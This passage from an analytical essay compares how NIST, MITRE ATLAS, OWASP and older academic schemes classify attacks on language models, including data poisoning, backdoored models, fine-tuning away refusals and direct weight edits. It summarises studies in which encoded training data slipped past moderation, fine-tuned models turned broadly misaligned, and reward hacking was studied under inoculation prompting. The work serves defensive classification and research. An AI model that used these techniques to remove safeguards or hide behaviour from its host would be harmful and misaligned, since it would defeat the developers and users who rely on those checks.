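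The supply-chain class also helps classify the backdoored update. The team that installs the update would classify it as supply-chain model poisoning, whatever the supplier did to produce it. If an outsider had corrupted the supplier's training examples, the supplier would classify the same attack as data poisoning. The classification depends on whose system the analyst is protecting, but it is definite for each organisation.

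The Exchange lists planting a backdoor and using it as separate attacks, much as ATLAS does. Its contents list puts "evasion after data poisoning" under attacks through input, because the attacker has to send the model the trigger. A developer who misses the poisoning may still be able to catch the trigger.

The classes come with their own controls, as the Berkeley group's did. In one version of the Exchange, OWASP lists data quality control, extra training data and deliberate distortion of the training data under data poisoning. It lists combining several models under the broad heading, so that control also applies to the other development-time classes. For a live system, the Exchange includes a control that uses traditional security measures to protect the integrity of the running model. A developer who knows the class can go straight to the relevant controls, which is harder with LLM04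 because nearly all its advice concerns data.

The categories can overlap because "data poisoning" refers to what the attacker corrupts, while the other names refer to where the attack happens. An intruder who breaks into the development environment and changes the training examples could fit two categories. The run-time category also includes tampering with the software that handles a model's input and output, which may leave every weight unchanged.

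Fine-tuning APIs are hard to classify for a different reason. The company trains a new version of its model while the service is running, on examples from a customer who is using the service as intended. If the examples remove refusals, data poisoning is the nearest class, but the customer who supplied the data also wants the result. Removing refusals from a downloaded open-weight model falls outside broad model poisoning, because whoever runs the altered model also altered it.

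## Whether the new entries extend the causative class

NIST's 2025 edition does without the word "causative", and so do the entries on poisoning from MITRE and OWASP. The attacks they describe could still belong to the old class under another name. Five attacks help to test this, because they differ in who controls the training and whose copy of the model changes:

- An outsider slips bad examples into the data on which a company fine-tunes its model.
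- A supplier publishes a model with a backdoor.
- A customer removes a model's refusals through a fine-tuning API.
- A person who has downloaded an open-weight model fine-tunes its refusals away.
- Someone edits a model's weights without any training.

### Fine-tuning as a form of training

The case for continuity begins with the fact that fine-tuning is training. In the formal game that Barreno and colleagues described, the defender's learning algorithm *H* turns training data *X* into a classifier, *f* = *H*(*X*). Fine-tuning starts from weights that somebody has already trained. If *W* stands for those starting weights, then:

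*f* = *H*(*W*, *X*)

Whoever chooses *X* still influences *f* by giving the algorithm examples to learn from. Training a system more than once is not new either. For example, an organisation might retrain SpamBayes every week.

The 2010 definition, "control over training data", also does not limit how much of the data the attacker controls. An API customer supplies every example in the fine-tuning set and so has more control than a spammer, but both have control over training data.

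An attack can aim to remove refusals and still belong to the causative class. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which poisoned data gives a model a backdoor word that works as a universal jailbreak. An attacker can plant the backdoor through the human feedback that developers collect from large numbers of people. This attacker is an outsider who corrupts someone else's training data, so the attack is causative even on the narrowest reading, and it defeats the same safeguards that an API customer removes.

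Direct edits are harder to include because they involve no training data. One argument for including them is that the Berkeley scheme allows only two kinds of influence, causative and exploratory. An exploratory attacker sends inputs to a system without changing what it has learned. Editing the weights changes what the system has learned, so the attack must be causative. This argument is convincing only if the two kinds were meant to cover every possible attack, but the Berkeley group was thinking of attackers who reach a system through its data.

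A better argument is that an edit can produce exactly the model that training would have produced. In a simplified spam filter, a word's score might be the share of training emails containing it that are spam. If 20 legitimate emails and no spam contain "invoice", its score is 0. An attacker who gets 60 emails containing the word into the training set as spam raises the score to 60/80, or 0.75. An intruder who changes the stored score to 0.75 produces the same filter. Bhagoji and colleagues reasoned similarly when they called data poisoning a special case of model poisoning in federated learning.

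NIST has nearly adopted this wider reading for predictive systems. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker at the training stage might control some of the data or labels, the model's parameters, or the code, "resulting in different types of poisoning attacks". This is close to the causative class, with parameters and code added as means of influence. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of the AI Exchange, similarly uses "poisoning" for manipulating a model's behaviour through its data, code, configuration or parameters.

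### Where the old definition stops fitting

The "invoice" example also supports the opposite view. A defender who screens the training set may find the 60 emails but will not find the number that the intruder typed in. Barreno and colleagues wanted an attack's class to determine which moves each side could make. The causative class would be much less useful for that purpose if it included the intruder.

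Anyone who widens the definition also has to decide where to stop. The table compares four readings of "causative" on four kinds of interference.

| Causative means control over | Altered training algorithm | Edited weights | Layers added to a finished model | Instructions in a retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | No | No | No |
| Training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No |
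| Anything that shapes the model's behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third reading is the narrowest that covers all five attacks. Its boundary is awkward, because an attacker can create a backdoor by adding a small network to a model without changing any of the original weights. It also has little to do with learning, which was the Berkeley group's subject.

The fourth reading is too broad. OWASP points out that documents retrieved by an application serve the same purpose as training data, since both control how the model behaves, and recommends protecting them in the same way. That is sensible advice for developers, but an attacker who hides instructions in a retrieved document changes the model's input and not its weights, so the attack is exploratory. Counting it as causative would make the causative and exploratory classes overlap, when they are meant to be separate.

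The Berkeley game also has a defender who runs the training. Poisoned examples fit this setup well, because the company chooses the starting weights *W* and the algorithm *H*, and the outsider can affect only the training data *X*. The API customer's attack has the same structure. But a supplier of a backdoored model chooses *W*, *H* and *X*, and the victim receives the trained model *f*.

When a victim then fine-tunes the supplied model, that model becomes the *W* of the victim's own training, and the attacker influences the result without touching the victim's data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived such fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived additional safety training. The 2010 definition does not cover influence through *W*, but the looser 2006 wording, "some measure of control over the training", arguably does.

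The causative class could instead include attacks that involve anyone's training, not just the victim's. NIST does this when it discusses malicious models built by third parties under training-time attacks. A backdoored model is then causative if the supplier trained the backdoor in, but the victim still has no training data to screen.

Ownership raises a more basic difficulty. A downloader who fine-tunes away refusals influences learning with control over training data, as the 2010 definition requires, but so does everyone else who trains a model, including the original developer. Barreno and colleagues did not need to exclude such people, because in their game the attacker always acts against whoever runs the system. Here the downloader runs the system and gets the model they want. Only the developer could be the defender, and after releasing *W* the developer can neither choose *H* nor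 inspect *X*.

The API customer is a less extreme case, because the company still runs the training and can refuse to serve the resulting model. It can also screen the training examples, although *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested eight attacks that basic content moderation of the dataset could not detect.

The argument that the new entries extend the causative class is therefore strong for poisoned examples and reasonable for the API customer. It also holds for a backdoor that a supplier trained into a model, if the class covers training by anyone. For the downloader, it requires reading the definition more literally than was probably intended, and direct edits need a new definition.

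### The five attacks in four schemes

In the table below, "stated" means the body's own text places the attack there or describes it closely. "Inferred" means the placement follows from an entry's wording, but the body does not make it. Every placement in the Berkeley column is inferred because the papers predate these attacks. The NIST numbers are the last digits of NIST's identifiers.

| Attack | Berkeley, 2006–2011 | NIST, 2025 | MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | OWASP Top 10 for LLMs, 2025 |
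|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider poisons fine-tuning data | Causative | Data poisoning, .013 (stated) | Training Data Poisoning (stated); Poison AI Model (inferred) | LLM04 (stated); LLM03 (stated) |
| Supplier publishes a backdoored model | Disputed: depends on whose training counts | Model poisoning, .051 (stated) | Poison AI Model, then Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, then AI Supply Chain Compromise (stated) | LLM03 (stated); LLM04 (stated) |
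| Customer removes refusals through an API | Causative, as a kind of insider attack | Fine-tuning circumvention, no number (stated); model or data poisoning (inferred) | No clear entry; Generative AI (inferred) | Empty; LLM04 fits loosely (inferred) |
| Downloader removes refusals from open weights | Disputed: fits the wording but not the game | Fine-tuning circumvention, no number (stated); model poisoning (inferred) | LLM Jailbreak (stated); Generative AI (stated); Poison AI Model (inferred) | Empty |
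| Someone edits weights without training | Empty | Model poisoning (stated, but disputed by the glossary) | Poison AI Model (stated); LLM Jailbreak if the edit removes refusals (stated) | LLM03 (stated) |

The three ATLAS entries for a backdoored model record successive steps, so they do not conflict. NIST also mentions backdoor poisoning, which has its own number (.023), in connection with malicious models. But Vassilev and colleagues treat the backdoor as something a malicious model makes possible, so .051 remains the obvious number for the supplier's attack.

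Other attacks fall under two entries because the definitions overlap. Bad training examples supplied by an outsider plainly fit ATLAS's entry for poisoning training data, but its entry for poisoning a model also mentions training on poisoned data. OWASP's LLM04 covers poisoned fine-tuning data, but a scenario under LLM03 also describes an attacker who poisons public datasets to help create a backdoor when others fine-tune on them, so that the model subtly favours certain companies. A developer could decide whether LLM03 applies as well as LLM04 by checking whether the examples came in a dataset from outside.

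A backdoored model falls under both entries too, because LLM03 covers the supplier and LLM04 covers the backdoor.

The two attacks that remove refusals each have two entries under NIST because fine-tuning circumvention overlaps with the glossary's definition of model poisoning. The API customer also controls training data, so data poisoning is another possible classification.

NIST's placement of a direct edit is disputed because the glossary restricts poisoning to the training stage. An edit that removes refusals also fits NIST's description of fine-tuning circumvention in every respect except the name.

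MITRE classifies by the adversary's aim, so three ATLAS entries could apply to the downloader and two could apply to a direct edit. An analyst who knew who changed the weights, and why, could usually choose between them.

The gaps are largest for attackers who are API customers. They fall outside ATLAS's entry on jailbreaking, and the broader Generative AI entry does not mention fine-tuning APIs. OWASP's list has no entry for people who knowingly remove refusals for their own use. LLM04 covers manipulated fine-tuning data, but customers who write their own examples have not manipulated anyone's data in the usual sense.

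OWASP's cell for the downloader is empty for the same reason, though LLM03 would apply if the downloader republished the altered model to deceive others. Invicti and Respan both report that the poisoning entry in the 2026 edition includes "fine-tuning subversion", which may narrow both gaps.

The current NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS schemes all clearly classify backdoored models, but they differ most in how they treat attacks by API customers. A backdoored model harms whoever installs it, so it concerns MITRE's investigators and OWASP's developers as much as NIST's researchers. An attack by an API customer weakens the company's control over its model or harms people other than the company and the customer.

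### Applying the three-part test

To reconcile an old class with a new attack, a taxonomy needs a rule that relates them, a single classification for each attack, and a useful result from that classification. NIST comes closest of the three bodies. Its rule is that interference with training is poisoning, whatever the attacker controls. This covers the whole causative class and relates it to model poisoning.

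The rule clearly classifies poisoned examples. It also clearly classifies a backdoor that a supplier has trained into a model, because NIST counts training by third parties too. Fine-tuning circumvention fits two classes under the rule, since it meets the definition of poisoning but appears separately under misuse. For direct edits, the rule leads to conflicting classifications.

NIST's classes are also less useful for the newer attacks. Vassilev and colleagues say that defences against poisoning of generative models largely overlap with those for predictive models, as one would expect if the new attacks extended the old class, but that finding the flaws introduced by model poisoning requires new approaches. They give no defences specific to fine-tuning circumvention. NIST therefore passes the test for poisoned examples, passes it only in part for backdoored models, and lists fine-tuning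 circumvention beside the old class rather than as part of it.

MITRE has no rule about learning, but its description of the Persistence tactic covers both old and new attacks. It says that adversaries often leave behind modified artifacts such as "poisoned training data or manipulated AI models". Both remain after the adversary has gone. The description applies to direct edits to a model as well as to bad training examples, so it avoids the dispute about training stages. However, it is too broad to define a class, because a stolen password can also give an adversary lasting access.

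ATLAS also does not classify each attack in just one way, partly by design. Its classifications can still show a defender at which steps someone could have intervened. This helps least against someone who downloads a model, because they do all of the fine-tuning offline. MITRE notes that adversaries can prepare some attacks offline, which makes them difficult to mitigate.

OWASP's Top 10 fails the first two conditions. LLM04's title covers both data and model poisoning, but OWASP defines only data poisoning there and covers direct tampering mainly in LLM03. This matters little, because the Top 10 is a ranked list and its compilers did not set out to relate classes of attack to each other. Developers can still get usable advice by reading both entries.

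The AI Exchange does better because its broad use of "poisoning" supplies a rule, and its classes of model poisoning give each organisation a fairly definite answer, with controls attached. OWASP also places backdoors and biased fine-tuning in AI agents under the existing headings of data poisoning, development-environment model poisoning and supply-chain model poisoning, and expressly avoids describing the mechanisms again. This is the clearest case of any of the bodies treating a new attack as an instance of an older class. It works because the organisation reading the Exchange is the victim. The Exchange has no such answer for the downloader and only an approximate one for the API customer.

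OWASP has also tried to connect the schemes. In September 2026 it announced an open "crosswalk" between its guidance and established security, risk and compliance frameworks, and said that the 2026 Top 10 has expanded mappings to NIST and ATLAS (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti, a single appendix maps the Top 10 to nine frameworks. The two from NIST are its AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, the companion document on generative AI. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is not among the nine, so a reader cannot use the appendix to get from OWASP's poisoning entry to NIST's fine-tuning circumvention.

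Even a complete mapping would not amount to a rule, because it can show that two entries correspond, but if both are ambiguous about direct edits, the mapping will be too. The appendix does refer to fixed versions of each framework, which protects readers from changes such as MITRE's replacement of its entry on publishing poisoned models.

### Proposals for a better scheme

Several papers from 2025 criticise the existing schemes, but not all of them address this problem. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of covering possible future ones, and for gaps in its coverage of content safety. The second criticism is consistent with the missing entry for the API customer, since refusals are a matter of content safety. It is less fair for open weights, which ATLAS now covers under LLM Jailbreak. ATLAS also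 doesn't rely entirely on documented attacks, since MITRE includes some techniques that it grades as only feasible.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) proposes to translate technical vulnerabilities into categories of business loss so that organisations can quantify their risks. It covers security, privacy, fairness and reliability, and presents this as an advantage over ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10. It concludes that researchers favour novel attacks, while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice.

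Classifying attacks by the loss they cause would probably group backdoors made with poisoned examples and backdoors made by editing the model directly, since either could do the same damage to a company that relied on the model. Someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals at home may cause no company a loss, so that attack could be hard to classify. This system may be enough for an auditor or insurer, but it doesn't record how an attack worked, which a reader needs to know to decide whether the attack is causative.

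In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) make the proposal most relevant to the five attacks. They argue that NIST's taxonomy lists some attacks more than once because it sorts them by the type of system and the attacker's objective. For example, indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" have separate numbers although, in their view, the two entries describe identical attacks, and model poisoning has three numbers. They instead divide attacks into eleven types by technical method, and link these to a separate list of eleven impacts.

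This gives the five attacks fairly clear places. Poisoned examples count as data poisoning, and a backdoored model counts as model poisoning. Removing refusals by fine-tuning, through an API or on a downloaded copy, is "adversarial fine-tuning". A direct edit also fits model poisoning, because Kiribuchi and colleagues list model tampering among the capabilities for that type.

Rowhammer is the one exception. It corrupts computer memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, and an attacker can use it to change a model's weights while they are in memory. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify this attack as a separate type because the method differs, even though the weights change just as they would in any other direct edit.

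Their comparison with the older schemes mistakenly lists adversarial fine-tuning among the attacks that NIST does not cover. Fine-tuning circumvention appears in the 2025 edition of NIST's report, both in a diagram and in the list of capabilities, but it has no number. NIST introduced numbers to help people refer to attacks precisely, and their table matches each of their types to a numbered entry. This is probably why the three specialists missed the attack, even though they relied heavily on NIST's report.

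Kiribuchi and colleagues found no entry for adversarial fine-tuning in ATLAS either. They used a version from before MITRE renamed its technique for tampering with models, probably in April 2025, so this finding is out of date for open weights. Their table also matches ATLAS's sub-technique for poisoning a model to both data poisoning and model poisoning, which independently supports the view that the sub-technique combines two kinds of attack.

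The guide divides these attacks partly by the attacker's access. Data poisoning and adversarial fine-tuning both work by training a model on examples the attacker has chosen, but a data poisoner injects examples into training data, while the other attacker can use a fine-tuning service or knows the model's internals. This is much the same distinction that strains the causative class, between interfering with someone else's training and directing one's own.

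Separating method from impact does help with attacks that have unusual aims. Vassilev and colleagues mention research in which an attacker used a fine-tuning API to extract personal information from a model's pre-training data. Under NIST's scheme the objective is privacy, so the attack belongs in a different part of the taxonomy from the removal of refusals. Kiribuchi and colleagues can call both attacks adversarial fine-tuning and record the leak and the bypassed safeguards as separate impacts.

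The links between attacks and impacts are incomplete, however. Kiribuchi and colleagues provide a table of attacks grouped by effect, which lists only prompt injection and adversarial fine-tuning under bypassed safeguards. Someone investigating why a model had stopped refusing would not find direct edits there. The table lists model poisoning under wasted computation and "interpretability malfunction" (a failure in explaining a model's decisions), but omits it from "model malfunction", where a reader would expect to find a backdoor that causes wrong answers. The links come from published demonstrations, so a missing link does not mean that the attack is impossible.

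The guide also excludes federated learning, because it does not fit the general diagram of an AI system that the types depend on. The guide therefore does not cover model replacement, the attack for which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the term "model poisoning".

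## Whether removing safeguards is poisoning or misuse

Whether an attack is causative depends on how the attacker influences the model. A second disagreement is about whom the attack harms. A backdoor in a downloaded model harms the person who relies on that model. Someone who trains away a model's refusals gets a model that obeys them against the developer's wishes, and any harm may fall only on people who never use it. People who define an attack by its mechanism can call both cases poisoning, while those who define it by its victim would call the second one misuse.

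NIST's definitions allow either answer, since fine-tuning circumvention meets the glossary's definition of poisoning but appears under misuse enablement.

### How little training it takes

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), one of the studies that NIST cites for fine-tuning circumvention, includes both attacks and accidents. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

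| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that encourage obedience but contain nothing harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

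The starting rates differ because Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt with each dataset. OpenAI had put great effort into GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, but training the model on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

The first two rows are clearly fine-tuning circumvention. The third has the same aim, but its examples look harmless when screened one by one, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. The last two rows represent a customer who only wants a more useful model. Qi and colleagues suggest that such a model may forget part of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its training to be harmless. The loss of safety is smaller than in the deliberate attacks, but a model that complies fully with almost a third of harmful requests is a serious problem for a customer who expected it to refuse.

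### Backdoors that deceive the company

In BadNets, the outside trainer deceives the customer. A customer who removes refusals can use the same technique to deceive the company that does the training. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they included three chosen words. The model's harmfulness rate was 63.3% with those words and 4.2% without them, not far above the original model's 1.8%. A company that checked the model using requests without the words would probably have passed it.

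Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, also disguised the training data. They attacked GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, which OpenAI had let them use early to look for weaknesses. They wrote the harmful examples in a code that the original model did not know, so no single example looked harmful. OpenAI's moderation system accepted this dataset, but when they submitted the harmful examples without the code, it flagged 99% of them and rejected the job.

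Halawi and colleagues then tested the model on 520 harmful instructions. It complied with 99.4% of them in code and none in plain English. The original GPT-4 had complied with 0.6%. GPT-4, acting as a safety checker, flagged only 4.2% of the coded answers as harmful. The fine-tuned model was less capable in code, but it still did better on a set of common-sense questions than Llama 2 70B, a leading open-weight model of the time. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not learn the code properly, so Halawi and colleagues expect such attacks to become more powerful as models improve.

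Both attacks use training examples to create a backdoor, and Halawi and colleagues compare theirs to traditional backdoor attacks. Traditional backdoors deceive the person who uses the model, but in these attacks that person knows the trigger and wants the behaviour, and the company that hosts the model is deceived.

The same kind of backdoor could also have a conventional victim. Suppose a bank fine-tunes an assistant on data from several sources, and an outsider slips in examples that make the assistant stop refusing requests when it reads a certain phrase. Both terms apply here, because the outsider has poisoned the bank's data and can now misuse its assistant. The universal jailbreak that an attacker can plant through human feedback works in much the same way.

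### The case for classifying by mechanism

The research organisation FAR.AI uses "data poisoning" most broadly. Its *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* applies the term to a range of situations. An attacker may build the whole fine-tuning dataset, mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, or contaminate a dataset that someone else controls. A developer may also collect data carelessly and include harmful examples without malicious intent. The related paper *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* evaluates all three situations across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that larger models are significantly more susceptible.

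The formula for fine-tuning, *f* = *H*(*W*, *X*), shows the reasoning behind this grouping. It includes the algorithm (*H*), the starting weights (*W*) and the data (*X*), but not why someone chose the data. An attacker and a careless developer who train the same model on the same examples with the same settings should therefore get much the same result.

A company that sells fine-tuning is in a similar position, because it can read a customer's training examples but has to guess the motive. A few harmful examples might come from an attacker, a researcher testing the model or a business that wants software to recognise abuse. Classifying cases by their data would at least rely on something the company can examine.

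Mixing examples of refusals into the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the remedies that Qi and colleagues tried, also helped across the different cases. With 100 refusals added to the 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. With 10 refusals added to the 10 examples that encouraged obedience, it fell from 87.3% to 13.0%. For Alpaca, where nobody had meant any harm, it fell from 31.8% to 19.7% at best. None of the models became as safe as the original, but the same remedy helped against both attacks and accidents, which is a practical reason to study them together.

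Classification by mechanism is also more stable. Someone might remove a model's refusals for private use and a year later give the model to a school without mentioning the change. The model now has a user who may expect those refusals, but its weights are the same, so it would be odd for the attack to change class.

This argument makes the category of poisoning too broad. If purpose is irrelevant, then fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, is poisoning whenever it weakens a model's refusals. FAR.AI's careless developer at least has harmful data. Defining poisonous data by its bad effects would make the classification depend on the result, and someone would have to decide for whom the result is bad. Requiring that somebody meant to cause the effect would make purpose relevant again.

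### The case for classifying by victim

A comparison of two kinds of damaged model provides better evidence for the other side. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) review and extend experiments they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant answers a user's request with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as praise for Nazi ideology or dangerous advice, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

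"Emergent Misalignment" compares a model fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The model trained on insecure code mostly continued to refuse explicitly harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. When a user wrote that they felt bored, for example, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. The second model complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment.

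This is close to the distinction that supporters of the victim criterion want. The first model is dangerous to whoever asks it for advice, and its refusals may make it look safe. The second does what its user asks, so its user is at less risk from it than other people are. Both result from fine-tuning on bad examples, so a class defined by that mechanism would group them together and omit the difference that matters most to someone deciding whether to use the model.

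A supporter of the mechanism criterion could reply that the two datasets teach different things, and that a finer description of the mechanism would separate them. Another control gives this reply some support. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, the same code did not produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers. But anyone writing a finer description would have to train and test models to find out which datasets belong together, because they could not tell from the code alone.

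Later work has confirmed the effect and shown how much it depends on the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares secure and insecure training in four model families, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, and finds that insecure training reduced alignment in all four. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models, but GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers in about 50% of cases. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication with GPT-4o in which the largest increase was 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception. Among the open models in the same paper, those that started out better aligned lost more alignment. Since the same dataset can leave one model almost unharmed and make another often give misaligned answers, a label on the dataset alone is a poor guide to who is at risk.

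Who the victim is also affects who will look for the damage. A company that installs a backdoored model wants to find the backdoor and has reason to report it. A customer who has removed a model's refusals wants to hide the change, and Halawi and colleagues showed how far such a customer can go to hide it. MITRE's treatment of uncensored models as tools reflects this difference, since an investigator usually starts from the crime rather than the model.

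NIST already uses a similar criterion for prompt attacks. In direct prompting the attacker is the system's main user, while in indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the main user is often the person harmed. Both attacks work in much the same way, by putting instructions into the model's input. If NIST applied this distinction to weights, it could define model poisoning as an attack on the model's user and fine-tuning circumvention as an attack by a user on the developer. That would remove the overlap between the two entries in most cases.

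In OWASP's insurance scenario, an attacker removes an open model's safety features and then deceives the companies that install it. The removal is misuse while the attacker has the only copy, and becomes poisoning once somebody else relies on the model. "Victim" is an awkward word for the developer of an open-weight model. If a researcher removes the refusals, studies the model and deletes it, the developer's restriction has failed but nobody has been harmed. It is more accurate to distinguish poisoning from safeguard removal by whose wishes the change overrides. Poisoning overrides the user's wishes and usually the developer's as well, while safeguard removal overrides only the developer's.

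### Harmless examples and triggers nobody chose

Both criteria assume that someone can identify the bad data or the person who supplied it. This is harder when the data contains nothing openly harmful. In a newer experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model with instructions to be "evil and misaligned", which they removed before training. Many sequences included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but none gave harmful advice. GPT-4o still became misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had a similar format to the training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

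More surprisingly, adding clean data can make poisoned data work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. The sequences contained no German. Qwen3-8B, the small open model they used, never answered in German after training on these alone. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

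Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. A reduced version of it needs only two numbers. Let *a* be how strongly the model connects German with the task of continuing number sequences, and *b* how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both the task and the name, so training on those examples requires only that

*a* + *b* = 1

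Many pairs of values satisfy this. Clarke and colleagues propose that regularisation, the penalty on complicated models, favours the task, which gives roughly *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. When Michael later asks for a short story, the task is absent, so only *b* counts and the model answers in English. Adding clean examples, which have the task but neither the name nor the German source, requires *a* = 0. The only solution is then *b* = 1, so the name makes the model answer in German on any subject. Real training would give values in between, but the example shows why adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor.

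The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the test of its work instead of doing the work, and paired them with a system prompt that asked for such behaviour. This safety technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to tie the unwanted behaviour to the prompt so that the model does not show it elsewhere. Each training set had 970 examples. When all of them were reward-hacking examples, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When only 20% were reward-hacking examples and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate did not change.

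The same example can be almost harmless in one training set and part of a backdoor in another, which is a problem for a definition of poisoning that rests on the data. Whether an example is poisoned then depends on the rest of the set. A supplier could in principle deliver data that passes every test on its own but becomes dangerous when a customer adds clean data. The customer would have supplied most of the examples, and the attack would fail without them, but it would be strange to call the customer an attacker.

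Fine-tuning could also make a model misaligned without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all looked aligned in standard tests, whatever the proportions. But they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt concerned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. A developer who failed to clean a set of programming examples could produce such a model by mistake. The model would in practice behave as if it had a backdoor, but without the deliberately chosen trigger that a backdoor requires.

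According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have induced emergent misalignment with harmless or unrelated data, but the usual tests do not adequately separate misalignment from a loss of ability. The paper proposes a benchmark and applies it to eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. The distinction matters for classification because a model that gives dangerous medical advice may have learned to give bad advice or may simply have become worse at medicine. Both models can harm patients, but only the first has acquired something like a harmful disposition.

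### Capability and objective in NIST's scheme

NIST's separation of capability from objective was meant for techniques that serve more than one end. Applied to these cases, including two variations on the experiments, it gives the following results:

| Case | Attacker's capability | Attacker's objective | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer removes refusals with harmful examples | Model control and training data control | Misuse enablement | Also meets the definition of poisoning |
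| A customer hides the removal behind a private trigger or code | The same | Misuse enablement | The backdoor deceives the company, not the user |
| An outsider plants a trigger that removes refusals from a bank's assistant | Training data control | Misuse enablement | The scheme does not record the bank as the victim |
| A supplier trains a model to give its users harmful advice | Model control | Integrity violation | None |
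| A customer weakens refusals with ordinary data | No attacker | None | Outside the scheme |
| A developer's mixture of data creates a trigger by accident | No attacker | None | Outside the scheme |

The separation works well for the four deliberate cases. It explains how a customer and a supplier can both use fine-tuning and still belong in different parts of the taxonomy. A single label, whether "poisoning" or "misuse", would leave out either the method they share or the difference between them.

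The attacker's objective does not always identify the victim, though. NIST defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that suits the attacker, but does not specify whose intentions count. A developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests intends it to refuse, so a customer who removes the refusals makes it misperform in that sense. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who exploit the trust that users place in these systems, so they probably had deceived users in mind. A third field, for the party whose wishes the attack overrides, would make clear whose intentions count. It would also show that the bank and the company that hosts a covertly altered model are both victims, although the attacker has the same objective in each case.

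An attacker's objectives are also harder to observe than their capabilities. The company in the experiment by Halawi and colleagues would have known that a customer had used its fine-tuning API, but not why part of the data looked like random letters. Any classification by objective will be provisional until someone investigates, and an analyst who has only the altered model may never be able to confirm it.

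### Damage without an attacker

NIST excludes failures that occur without an adversary, so the last two rows of the table are outside its scope. There is a reasonable case against this exclusion, because an unplanned failure can harm users just as much as a planned one. Qi and colleagues imagine a customer who fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high-school students and trusts it to keep its original safeguards. If the safeguards weaken unnoticed, the students may receive harmful content and the customer may be legally liable.

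Qi and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows that harmless data can weaken refusals might search for the harmless dataset that weakens them most. An innocent customer could upload the same file, so a taxonomy that covers only one of these cases makes the classification depend on the uploader's intent, which the file does not show.

But the word "attack" is informative, because an attacker adapts to defences, as the customer with a private code did, unlike someone who weakens a model by accident. A company might also close an attacker's account, but it should warn an innocent customer and help them repair the model. If a catalogue counted every customer who weakened a model's refusals by mistake, accidents could easily outnumber attacks, and readers would learn little from the count about what adversaries do.

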